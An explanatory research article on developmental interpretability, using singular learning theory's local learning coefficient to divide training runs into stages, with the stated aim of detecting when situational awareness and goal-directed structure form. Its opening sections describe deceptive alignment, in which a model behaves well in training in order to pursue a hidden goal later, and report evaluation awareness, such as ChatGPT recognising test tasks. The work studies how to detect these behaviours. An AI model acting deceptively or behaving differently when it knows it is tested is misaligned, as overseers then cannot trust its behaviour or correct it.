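# Detecting when situational awareness and goal-directed structure form during neural network training

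## What is to be detected, and the mathematics behind the proposal

A neural network starts training with random weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An optimisation algorithm, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. Developers follow the loss closely, but they can learn little from it about what structure has formed inside the network. Two networks with the same loss may compute their answers in different ways and behave differently on inputs outside the training data.

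Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than twenty years, is a theory of Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many weight settings give the same behaviour. Since 2023, researchers around the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the research organisation Timaeus have drawn on SLT to study how networks change during training. They probe the shape of the loss around a network's weights at checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from the whole training run, and look for the moments when that shape changes. If new internal structure changes the shape, the method might show when a model develops properties that worry safety researchers, such as knowledge of its own situation or internal structure that serves a goal.

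### Situational awareness, goals and deceptive alignment

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. The clearest cases involve evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that lets a model tell a test from real use. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes tasks in which ChatGPT had to choose between honesty and misreporting. ChatGPT often remarked that these were a "Redwood task", apparently a reference to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A model may also be aware of a test without saying so. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that simple classifiers that read the internal activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct can separate test prompts from real ones.

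Goal-directed structure is internal structure that makes a model steer toward an outcome across varied situations. For example, software agents might be trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner. One agent may memorise a sequence of turns. It gets stuck if the usual corridor is walled off, so it has little or no goal-directed structure. Another may locate the cheese and plan a path to it, whatever the layout. A third may steer flexibly toward the corner itself. All three earn the same reward in training. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the SLT group, treats this as a general problem of underspecification: different solutions can agree on the training data but behave differently on other inputs.

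Deceptive alignment becomes possible when a model has both a goal like the corner and situational awareness. A deceptively aligned model has a goal other than the one its developers tried to instil. It understands that it is in training and that training will change it if it acts on that goal, so it behaves well for now in order to pursue the goal later. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025), the executive director of Timaeus, gives deceptive alignment as the classic example of two models that behave identically in training and diverge after release.

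Some arguments about how likely this is depend on the order in which its ingredients appear. Suppose a model understands what its trainers want before it has a settled goal. Gradient descent can then make that understanding into the goal, since the concept already exists and a rival goal would earn less reward on every example where the two disagree. Suppose instead that a goal like the maze corner forms first and extends beyond the current task, and the model comes to understand its training only afterwards. It can then use that understanding to earn full reward for the sake of its existing goal, which leaves gradient descent nothing to correct. Sceptics of deceptive alignment hold that language models follow the first, harmless order, because pre-training on text supplies concepts such as following instructions and respecting ethical norms long before later training gives a model far-reaching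 goals. They add that ordinary text teaches a model little about its own situation. That premise looks weaker now that the web contains many chatbot transcripts and articles on how developers train chatbots.

The dispute is about when each ingredient forms, and people have mostly argued it by reasoning about what gradients would do. If we could detect when each ingredient formed during a training run, we could check the order directly, at least for that run. Developers could also closely examine only the few checkpoints around those points.

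*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that strategic deception is an intentional description, one that attributes mental states such as beliefs and desires to a system. Research on the internals of networks has so far mostly produced algorithmic descriptions, which specify what a component computes. The same gap between the two kinds of description exists for "awareness" and "goal". A change in the shape of the loss can at best indicate that some new computation has formed, and someone must still argue that this computation amounts to the network knowing that it is in training.

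### Developmental interpretability

The proposal goes back to *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), which Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others wrote after the first conference on singular learning theory and AI alignment. Interpretability research usually tries to work out what the parts of a finished network do. Developmental interpretability would instead study how the network's structure forms during training. The working hypothesis is that enough of this structure forms in phase transitions, relatively sudden reorganisations like the freezing of water, for these to serve as the units of study. The motivating examples included the appearance of induction heads, components of a language model that together continue a sequence seen earlier in the same text, and superposition in toy models, where a network represents more features than it has neurons.

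Hoogland, Murfet and their co-authors gave three reasons for focusing on transitions. First, transitions clearly occur. Second, they should be easy to spot, because in physics measurable quantities change sharply at a transition. Third, they may be universal, meaning that different networks go through similar transitions, as different mice grow similar organs.

The link to the loss landscape is a conjecture. Singular learning theory describes learning with the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all weight settings. As data accumulate, the bulk of that distribution can jump from one region of weights to another. A training run instead moves a single point through the space of weights, and *Towards Developmental Interpretability* concedes that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle. It still conjectures that most of the sudden changes observed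 during training are transitions in the theory's sense, because the geometry of the loss shapes both processes. At the time, the group had checked the details by hand in the toy models of superposition.

The proposal described a modest and an ambitious way to improve safety. In the modest version, researchers would learn to detect when structure changes during training, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and place it among the other structures in the network, so that evaluators and interpretability researchers would know when and where to look. In the ambitious version, developers could intervene to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming (the example given was "deceptiveness"), or abort the run when they detect the transition. *Announcing Timaeus* (Timaeus, 2023) repeated the ambition a few months later, suggesting that finding and understanding transitions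 could lead to evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing.

The 2023 proposal names situational awareness in a short list of things that alignment plans need from interpretability, alongside detecting deception and identifying which concepts a model uses in its reasoning. It frames situational awareness as a question: does the model know the difference between its training and deployment environments? The near-term plan contained nothing aimed at that question. Its first six months were for sanity checks on superposition, induction heads and other networks already known to contain identifiable circuits. Timaeus (2024), in *Timaeus's First Four Months*, expected a new and still theoretical line of work on which solutions learning favours to improve the understanding of "goal-directedness and power-seeking". Both targets are therefore part of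 the programme's stated purpose, but these documents describe no experiment for either.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* also lists ways the idea could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with a few large structures such as induction heads forming suddenly and almost everything else developing gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each one might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to reinterpret the whole model every time. Or the structures might form in clean transitions, but understanding them would not be enough to understand the finished model. For situational awareness, rare transitions seem the most serious risk. A model could well learn fact by fact that it is a language model, that developers run tests, and that tests have a certain style, with no single moment at which it becomes aware.

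A researcher from the group raised a related worry in the discussion under the Timaeus announcement. Large transitions, such as the onset of in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt), should be the easiest to find because they change how the whole network computes. But the programme could fail to help with alignment if the transitions that matter for it are all small and finding them takes a great deal of computing power or much finer tools.

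By early 2024, Timaeus had begun to speak of developmental stages instead of transitions, after finding changes in small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) that were consistent with the theory's transitions but did not look fast when measured in training steps. The group no longer needed all structure to form in stages, only enough of the important structure.

Watanabe has been more guarded about what inspecting a network can reveal. In his *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), he wrote that a parameter's role in a singular model is not uniquely determined, so checking the parameters cannot establish whether the learning follows the designer's intention. He also counted phase transitions among the problems for alignment. The SLT group starts from the same loose relation between weights and behaviour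 and tries to measure it.

### The local learning coefficient

Degeneracy is the extent to which a network's weights can change near a given setting without changing the loss. Hoogland illustrates it with a neuron of the common ReLU type, which outputs zero whenever its input falls below a threshold. If the input always falls below the threshold, the neuron is dead, and its outgoing weights can take any value because they only multiply zero. Once the network uses the neuron, those weights lose that freedom. The geometry of the loss therefore depends on the network's structure, in this case on whether it uses the neuron.

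The local learning coefficient, or LLC, puts a number on degeneracy. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volumes. Take a weight setting w₀ at a local minimum of the loss, where no nearby setting does better. (The loss here is the average over the whole data distribution, which a finite training set only approximates.) Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the nearby settings whose loss exceeds that of w₀ by less than ε. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero the volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case it does so according to a power law:

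V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The constant c depends on details of the basin. The exponent λ is the LLC.

Consider a model with a single weight w. If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2·ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), its length is 2·ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 under w², but only from about 0.63 to 0.2 under w⁴. The LLC is lower for w⁴ because its minimum is flatter, so more values of w are nearly perfect.

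In the ordinary case of classical statistics, the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of d squares, one for each parameter. Each direction contributes a factor of ε^(1/2) to the volume, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2) and the LLC is d/2. Counting parameters therefore works as a measure of complexity for a model such as linear regression, but it stops working when the loss does not change along some directions. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, Murfet gives the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares. Two directions do not affect the loss, so the LLC is 4, where the parameter count would suggest 5.

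Neural networks also have minima that no sum of squares describes. Lau and colleagues compare two losses in two weights. For w₁² + w₂² the LLC is 1, as the ordinary rule requires. For w₁² · w₂⁴ it is 1/4. This second loss is zero along both axes, so there are whole lines of perfect settings that cross at the origin, and the fourth power makes the valley around one of them very flat. The general definition allows for such crossings with an extra factor:

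V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. A result from algebraic geometry shows that λ is always a rational number. When m = 1, the formula reduces to the power law above.

The LLC can also be interpreted in terms of information. The smaller the set of nearly perfect settings, the more bits it takes to specify which part of the surrounding region it occupies. Each time the tolerance halves, the description grows by about λ bits, or about 100 bits for a minimum with an LLC of 100.

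People often paraphrase this by saying that simple solutions sit in broad basins, which Hoogland warns can mislead. Multiplying the loss w² by 0.0001 makes the basin a hundred times wider, but the LLC remains 1/2 because only the constant c has changed. Murfet also stressed to Filan that a low LLC does not mean a short description. A network that computes something important twice, so that one copy can fail without harm, may count as more degenerate than one that computes it once. A structure that reliably serves a goal could therefore lower the LLC through such redundancy while also raising it through the machinery the structure needs.

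The LLC does not change under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so two descriptions of essentially the same model get the same value. It does depend on the data distribution, because the loss does. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a checkpoint with noisy gradient steps and averaging the rise in loss. This gives one number for the whole network. An increase in that number means the weights have become more tightly constrained, which could happen because the model has learned French grammar or because it has learned to recognize when it is being tested.

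### Free energy and the critical sample size

The LLC bears on when structure appears because it enters a formula for what Bayesian learning favours. After n training examples, the posterior probability of a weight setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples. Adding this up over a region of weights around a solution w₀ gives a total, Z, that measures how much probability the region holds. The free energy of the region is F = −log Z, so the lowest free energy marks the most probable region. Watanabe's central theorem, which Lau and colleagues adapt to the neighbourhood of a single solution, gives its behaviour for large n:

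F ≈ n · Lₙ(w₀) + λ · log n

The first term is the misfit to the data and the second is the complexity. The logarithms are natural ones.

A rough calculation gives the second term. The total contains the factor exp(−n·Lₙ(w₀)), whose negative logarithm is the first term. Dividing it out leaves a sum over nearby settings, each weighted by exp(−n × excess loss). This weight is close to 1 when the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 when it is well above 1/n, so the sum is roughly the volume of settings whose excess loss is below ε = 1/n. By the definition of the LLC, that volume is about c·(1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant.

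Now compare two solutions, a simple one with higher loss and a complex one with lower loss. Write ΔL for the extra loss of the simple solution and Δλ for the extra LLC of the complex one. The complex solution has the lower free energy once its saving in loss, n·ΔL, exceeds its extra complexity cost, Δλ·log n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state the condition by setting the two equal:

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

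The left side grows with n, so there is one large value of n at which the two sides are equal, called the critical sample size. The posterior concentrates on the simple solution below this size, even though the other solution fits better.

Suppose the complex solution has an LLC higher by 100 and a loss lower by 0.01. The ratio of these differences is 10,000, and n/log n reaches that value at about 117,000 examples.

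| Examples (n) | Loss penalty of the simple solution (0.01 × n) | Complexity penalty of the complex solution (100 × log n) | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 921 | simple |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,151 | simple |
| 117,000 | 1,170 | 1,167 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,382 | complex |

The switch is abrupt. Free energies are logarithms of probabilities, so a difference of 10 between two regions means odds of about 22,000 to 1. In this example, the odds go from 22,000 to 1 for the simple solution at roughly 115,600 examples to 22,000 to 1 for the complex one at roughly 117,800, a window of about two per cent of n. In the theory, this jump is a phase transition. The critical size rises to about 1.4 million if the loss difference is 0.001 instead of 0.01, and falls to about 9,100 if the LLC difference is 10 instead of 100.

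The formula is an approximation for large n that drops smaller terms. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critique by a writer otherwise sympathetic to the theory, argues that finite size and high dimension limit its use for real networks. Also, n counts examples in Bayesian learning, not steps of SGD. Murfet told Filan that applying the prediction to training is not rigorously justified, and that one can only make the prediction and check whether it holds.

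In the discussion under the Timaeus announcement, he had described what to look for. Suppose a run lingers near one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient vanishes) and then moves to another with lower loss. For a Bayesian transition to underlie that move, the main requirement, at least when n is large, is that the second point have the higher LLC. Researchers can test this by estimating the LLC before and after the move.

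## Dividing a training run into stages with the learning coefficient

To compare the LLC before and after a move between two solutions, researchers must know when the move happens, which they don't know in advance in an ordinary training run. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, therefore estimated the LLC at checkpoints across the whole run and looked for plateaus in the curve. On the Bayesian picture, the LLC should hold steady while training stays near one solution and change while it moves to another. A plateau would then mark the end of one change and the start of the next, and the stretch between two plateaus is a developmental stage.

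*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2025) uses the learning coefficient to identify stages in the training of two small transformers, one trained on text and one on regression problems. In the post *stagewise development in neural networks*, which accompanied the paper's first version, the group claimed that probing the loss landscape reveals stages in a "model- and data-agnostic way". This claimed generality is the method's main attraction for detecting situational awareness or goals, because nobody knows what the corresponding structure would look like inside a network.

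### Estimating the coefficient at one checkpoint

Nobody can directly measure the volume of nearly perfect settings in a space with three million dimensions. The estimator that Lau and colleagues proposed replaces the volume with the average rise in loss over weights sampled near the checkpoint. The samples follow the localized posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favours low loss and stays close to the checkpoint. Write w* for the checkpoint's weights, ℓ(w) for the average loss on the data and n for the number of training examples. The localized posterior gives each weight setting w a probability proportional to

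exp( −nβ · ℓ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

The inverse temperature β sets how much the loss counts, and the localization strength γ sets how much the distance from w* counts. The estimate is then

LLC estimate = nβ · (mean of ℓ(w) over the samples − ℓ(w*))

The estimate matches the definition by volumes if we ignore the distance term and assume the simple power law. The volume of settings whose excess loss is below s then grows like s^λ, so the volume of settings whose excess loss is close to s is proportional to s^(λ−1). The localized posterior weights these settings by exp(−nβ·s). The mean of s under the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, for a single weight with loss w², the samples of w follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). Their mean loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is 1/2, which matches the definition by volumes.

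This example estimates the learning coefficient at two checkpoints, using invented losses and the value of nβ that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, 21.7. The first checkpoint has a loss of 4.00, and eight sampled weight settings have losses of 7.9, 8.3, 8.6, 8.4, 8.2, 8.5, 8.7 and 8.2. Their mean is 8.35, which is 4.35 above the checkpoint's loss, so the estimate is 21.7 × 4.35, or about 94. A later checkpoint has a loss of 3.90 and a mean sampled loss of 8.50, so the gap is 4.60 and the estimate is about 100. The later checkpoint fits the text better, and randomly moving its weights raises its loss more, so its weights are more tightly constrained.

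The invented losses are realistic in size, since published estimates of the learning coefficient for this model are of the order of 100. The model chooses among 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and a uniform guess among these has a loss of about 8.5. With the invented losses, the typical sampled network would therefore predict text little better than chance, and its loss would be far outside the vanishingly small tolerance in the definition.

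### The sampler and its settings

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples. It starts at w* and repeats this step many times:

w ← w − (h/2) · ( nβ · ∇ℓₘ(w) + γ · (w − w*) ) + noise

Here h is the step size, and ∇ℓₘ(w) is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m examples. The noise is Gaussian with variance h, drawn separately for each weight. (The journal version omits the minus sign and has γ/2 in place of γ. The form above follows from the localized posterior defined here.) The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise moves them in random directions. A sequence of these steps is called a chain.

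In the theory, β equals 1/log n, which would make nβ about 324,000 for the language model's five million training sequences. The gradient term would be so large that the sampler would need a tiny step size to stay stable, the noise would hardly matter, and each chain would have to run for a very long time. Hoogland and colleagues instead set nβ to m/log m, which gives 21.7 for a batch of 100 sequences. One can read nβ as an effective sample size. A low value lets the sampler accept parameter settings with much higher loss, so the estimate describes the loss landscape at a coarser scale.

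The localization strength γ keeps the chain near the checkpoint. If it is too weak, the chain can escape to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, and the estimate turns negative. If it is too strong, the chain can't explore flat directions. With the language model's settings (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), a weight with loss w² contributes about 0.15 to the estimate instead of 0.5, while a weight with loss 100·w² contributes 0.49. Hoogland and colleagues advise making γ as small as possible without letting chains escape.

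The step size determines how fast the chain moves. If it is too small, the estimate has not converged when the chain ends, and if it is too large, the updates become unstable and the estimate diverges. To detect these failures, the researchers plot the running estimate against the number of steps. They sweep over a grid of settings at the final checkpoint and then test the chosen values on earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can make the estimate diverge near the beginning.

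Other researchers have tuned the sampler differently. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a follow-up on the same kind of regression model, looks for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the 2024 procedure to a language model but uses its own values.

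| Study | nβ | γ | Step size | Chains × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 21.7 | 100 | 0.001 | 20 × 200 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.0003 | 10 × 5,000 (first 1,000 discarded) |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure*, regression | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 8 × 4,000 (first 2,500 discarded) |
| *Differentiation and Specialization*, language model | 30 | 200 | 0.001 | 4 × 200 |

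The localization strengths for regression models alone differ by a factor of more than a thousand. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a separate study of small networks, the step size varies by a factor of 300 across five experiments. Since the estimate depends on these choices, LLC values cannot be compared across studies. Within a run, researchers hold the settings fixed and look at the shape of the LLC curve.

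The definition of the LLC also assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum of the loss, but a network in mid-training usually is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates with enough localization, but left open why. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) works around the problem in deep linear networks (networks with no nonlinear step) by replacing the correct labels with the checkpoint's own outputs, which makes the checkpoint a minimum by construction.

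Estimating a whole LLC curve can take longer than training a small model. Training the language model took about 6 hours on a single GPU, and estimating the LLC across its checkpoints took about 200 hours. For repeat runs, the group used fewer chains and reduced the estimation time to about two hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with one and a half hours for training.

### From a curve to boundaries

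The LLC estimates are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed at each checkpoint. Every checkpoint then receives the same sequence of noise and data batches, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. They fit a Gaussian process (a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points) to the estimates and compute the fitted curve's slope against the logarithm of training time. They use the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. Stage boundaries are the checkpoints where this slope is zero.

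At a peak or trough, the slope passes through zero, so the boundary is easy to place. But a rising curve can also flatten briefly without its slope reaching zero, then keep rising. To handle such cases, the researchers count a point as a plateau if its slope is below a set tolerance in absolute value and closer to zero than the slopes on either side. Without the last condition, several neighbouring checkpoints would become boundaries.

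Hoogland and colleagues list the choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to use time or its logarithm, and the tolerance. Once these are set, the division is automatic. The tolerance matters a good deal in practice because, in each of their two runs, two of the four boundaries are flat stretches between stages in which the LLC moves in the same direction, rather than peaks or troughs.

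The procedure also identifies stages in retrospect, from a completed curve. A developer following a run live could not recognise a plateau until the LLC had started to move again, some way into the next stage.

### A small language model

The language model has about 3.4 million parameters. Its only processing layers are two attention layers with eight heads each, which let it draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The group trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of texts. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and based most of their analysis on every tenth checkpoint.

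| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | bigrams |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common n-grams |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | none found |

The entries in the last column come from separate measurements that do not use the LLC. For the first 900 steps, the researchers counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, and compared the model's predictions with these bigram frequencies, which are the best predictions a model can make from the current token alone. The match was closest at the 900-step boundary, where the model's score was only 0.3 above the best possible value.

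After 900 steps the model began to use token order. The researchers tested this by setting the positional embedding, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text, to zero. Before step 900 this made almost no difference to the loss at any position they measured, and afterwards it raised the loss. Over the same period the model became much better at completing common sequences of three and four tokens. To rule out a general improvement from using more context, they divided the model's average loss at the same position in ordinary text by its loss on the final token of 1,000 common sequences.

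The induction circuit, which needs heads in both layers, forms over the next two stages. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, the circuit should predict "urs". A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one just before it, so the position of "urs" holds the information that it follows a "D". At the second "D", an induction head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

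Hoogland and colleagues measured both kinds of head on random token sequences, where knowledge of language doesn't help. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token from 6,500 to 17,000 steps. Between 8,500 and 17,000 steps, two second-layer heads began to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and the model became better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, the usual measure of in-context learning. The text samples show the same change, with the model predicting the fragments of "Dursley" better once the name has appeared.

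The dip in the LLC between 6,500 and 8,500 steps is small, but the stage boundaries at those two steps depend on it. A change of 1.57 in the estimate corresponds to a change of only 0.07 in the gap between the sampled losses and the checkpoint's loss. However, the researchers repeated the run with five random seeds, each with different starting weights and data order, and the first four stages appeared every time, so the dip is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The final stage was less stable. The procedure split it in two in three of the five runs, and the researchers drew no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy late in training.

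The runs with different seeds all use the same architecture and data, and Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other transformers go through the same stages. They suspect, for instance, that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens makes the plateau at 900 steps more prominent, because each bigram would be rarer with a larger vocabulary.

### A regression transformer

The other network is much smaller, with two layers and 51,717 parameters, and it solves linear regression problems. Each problem has a hidden vector t of four numbers. The network sees up to eight examples, each with an input x (also four numbers) and an output y, which is t·x plus noise. It has to predict the next y. Since t differs from problem to problem, the network can only do well by inferring t from the examples, which makes this a clean case of in-context learning. The group trained the network for 500,000 steps and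 estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predictions that ignore the examples |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | in-context learning |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | worse on large inputs; some weights shrink to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
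| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | none found |

At first the network learns to predict roughly zero for every input, which is the best guess if it ignores the examples, because the hidden vectors average out to zero. The average squared prediction reaches its minimum shortly after 1,000 steps. The network then learns to use the examples, and the LLC increases by far the most during this change.

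The two stages in which the LLC falls are the more interesting ones for detection. The loss barely moves between 40,000 and 320,000 steps, so judging by the loss alone, the network has almost finished learning. Hoogland and colleagues also tested the network on inputs from a wider range than the training data. Its in-context learning got worse on inputs more than about three times the usual size, while it kept improving slightly on typical ones. Over the same period, many weights in its last normalization layer (a step that rescales activations) went to zero, although training included no explicit penalty on large weights. The researchers suggest that this shrinkage accounts for part of the fall in the LLC, since a zero weight makes other weights irrelevant. This is the best example in the two runs of a change in behaviour outside the training distribution that shows up in the LLC and hardly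 at all in the loss.

The boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are also visible in the loss curve, so here the LLC adds information mainly at 126,000 and 320,000 steps. All five seeds produced the same five stages, with little variation between them. The last stage is again doubtful because the LLC rises by 3.56 during it, which is less than the standard deviation between estimates made at the same checkpoint with different sampling seeds (about 4.2, averaged over training).

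### Checks against other measures

A simpler way to study the landscape is to measure its curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Large entries mean that the loss rises steeply as the weights move. The LLC can differ between losses that have the same Hessian. For example, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²·w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their LLCs there are 1/2 and 1/4. Conversely, rescaling the loss changes the Hessian but not the LLC.

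For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the steepest curvature, and its trace, which adds up the curvature over all directions. The LLC and the curvature rose together early in the in-context learning stage. From about 20,000 steps the LLC kept rising while the curvature fell. Both fell after 40,000 steps, until the curvature began to rise at about 120,000. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. In the researchers' explanation, the few steepest directions dominate these measures, while the LLC responds to the many directions in which the loss is nearly flat. They also report that the computation needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the computation for the full Hessian grows with the square of that number.

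The first version included a second method, which the revised version drops. It records the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, projects them onto three dimensions, and searches the path for sharp turns and for points it seems to orbit. In the language model, the researchers found such features at 7,000 and 17,700 steps, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000, but none near 900 or 8,500. In the regression model, they found them at 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900 steps. The first three are only roughly near boundaries, and the fourth is far from the boundary at 320,000. This is weak support for the exact boundaries, though it suggests that some of the changes are large enough to bend the path of the network's overall behaviour.

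The measurements of bigrams, heads and outliers provide stronger support, but they are not a blind test, because Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for changes that fitted the stages. Researchers had described induction circuits in detail before 2024, so good measures for them already existed. The group did not report how often the same measures would seem to fit boundaries placed at random. They write that the stages "roughly coincided" with significant changes in structure and behaviour, and they leave to future work the question of whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure or only accompany them.

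The link to the Bayesian theory is looser still. In most of the stages the loss falls while the LLC rises, as the theory expects of a transition from a simple solution to a more complex one. In the stages where both fall, the free energy formula favours the later solution at every sample size, so it does not explain why a Bayesian learner would have settled on the earlier one first. The formula also does not correctly predict when the transitions happen. Between 8,500 and 17,000 steps, the language model's loss falls by 0.40 and its LLC rises by 8.62. Putting these estimates into the formula for the critical sample size gives about 100 sequences, but the model had already seen 850,000 by step 8,500. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026), which applies the method to reinforcement learning agents, still calls the connection between the theory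 and stages in SGD training conjectural.

### What the boundaries miss

The researchers found no significant change in the last stage of either run. For the language model, this stage lasts 33,000 of the 50,000 steps, and the loss falls by 0.34, almost as much as when the induction heads form. The model evidently kept learning during this two thirds of its training, but the LLC rose by only 1.77, and the researchers could not tell from the available measures what the model had learned. Situational awareness that builds up fact by fact could easily develop during such a stage, with no stage boundary to mark it.

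A stage boundary can also come long after the process that matters has begun. To connect the two layers of the induction circuit, a second-layer head must read from the same directions in the model's internal representation that a first-layer head writes to. Hoogland and colleagues computed from the weights how strongly each pair of heads was connected in this way. The heads that later became the induction circuit began to connect near the start of the n-gram stage, shortly after 900 steps, but the induction heads formed only between 8,500 and 17,000 steps. They conclude that the model laid the foundations of the circuit before its outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. The 900-step boundary did not reveal this, because the LLC was rising for other reasons at that point. The researchers could trace the early connections only because they knew from the finished model which heads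 to look at. Developers would not know which heads to look at for a capability whose mechanism is still unknown, and if they waited for a boundary, they could miss the period in which the structure was easiest to alter.

A single stage can also contain several developments. In the regression run, the network develops in-context learning in the first half of the period from 1,000 to 40,000 steps, and by about 23,000 steps it has stopped improving at using the later examples in a problem. In the second half, its embedding (the layer that turns inputs into internal vectors) begins to lose one of its dimensions, and several attention heads settle into fixed patterns that ignore the input. The LLC climbs more slowly once the embedding starts to change, but it does not level off, so the procedure records one stage. The tests on unusually large inputs suggest further subdivisions that the procedure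 also misses.

Hoogland and colleagues expect that only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, affect the degeneracy of the whole network enough to produce separate plateaus. The ability to recognise a test might affect predictions on only a small fraction of texts, so its effect on the full network's LLC could be hidden by the effects of everything else the model learns at the same time.

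Even when a boundary appears, it shows when the model changed but not what changed. The researchers compare the LLC with progress measures, each of which tracks one mechanism and can be designed only after someone has worked out how that mechanism operates. The LLC can be measured without that knowledge, but interpreting a change in it still requires specific tests. In the language model, these were tests for bigrams, n-grams and two kinds of attention head, which the researchers had to devise themselves. To find out whether a boundary in a larger model was related to situational awareness, they would need a test for situational awareness that they could run on the checkpoints on either side.

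## What toy models show about the link between coefficient and structure

In a small enough network, researchers can use methods other than the LLC to work out what the network has learned. They can then check whether the LLC changes whenever the network's structure changes, and only then.

### Polygons in a model of superposition

The best understood case is the toy model of superposition. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a version with 18 parameters. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and has to reconstruct them. Only one input is non-zero at a time, so the network can store more than two of them. Each input has two weights, which give it a direction in a plane, and a bias, which the network adds to the matching output before the ReLU.

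The directions form a regular polygon at the solutions that matter. In the hexagon, every input has its own direction. In the pentagon, one input has no direction, and the network always outputs zero for it. In a variant of the pentagon, the network always outputs that input's average value, 1/12, instead.

For these three solutions, the LLC is half the number of independent directions in weight space along which the loss rises. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so the loss rises along 17 of the 18 directions and the LLC is 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused input's two weights and bias can also vary without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. In the variant, changing any of those three numbers raises the loss, so the LLC is again 8.5.

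| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.111 | not known | 5.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon with constant guess | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

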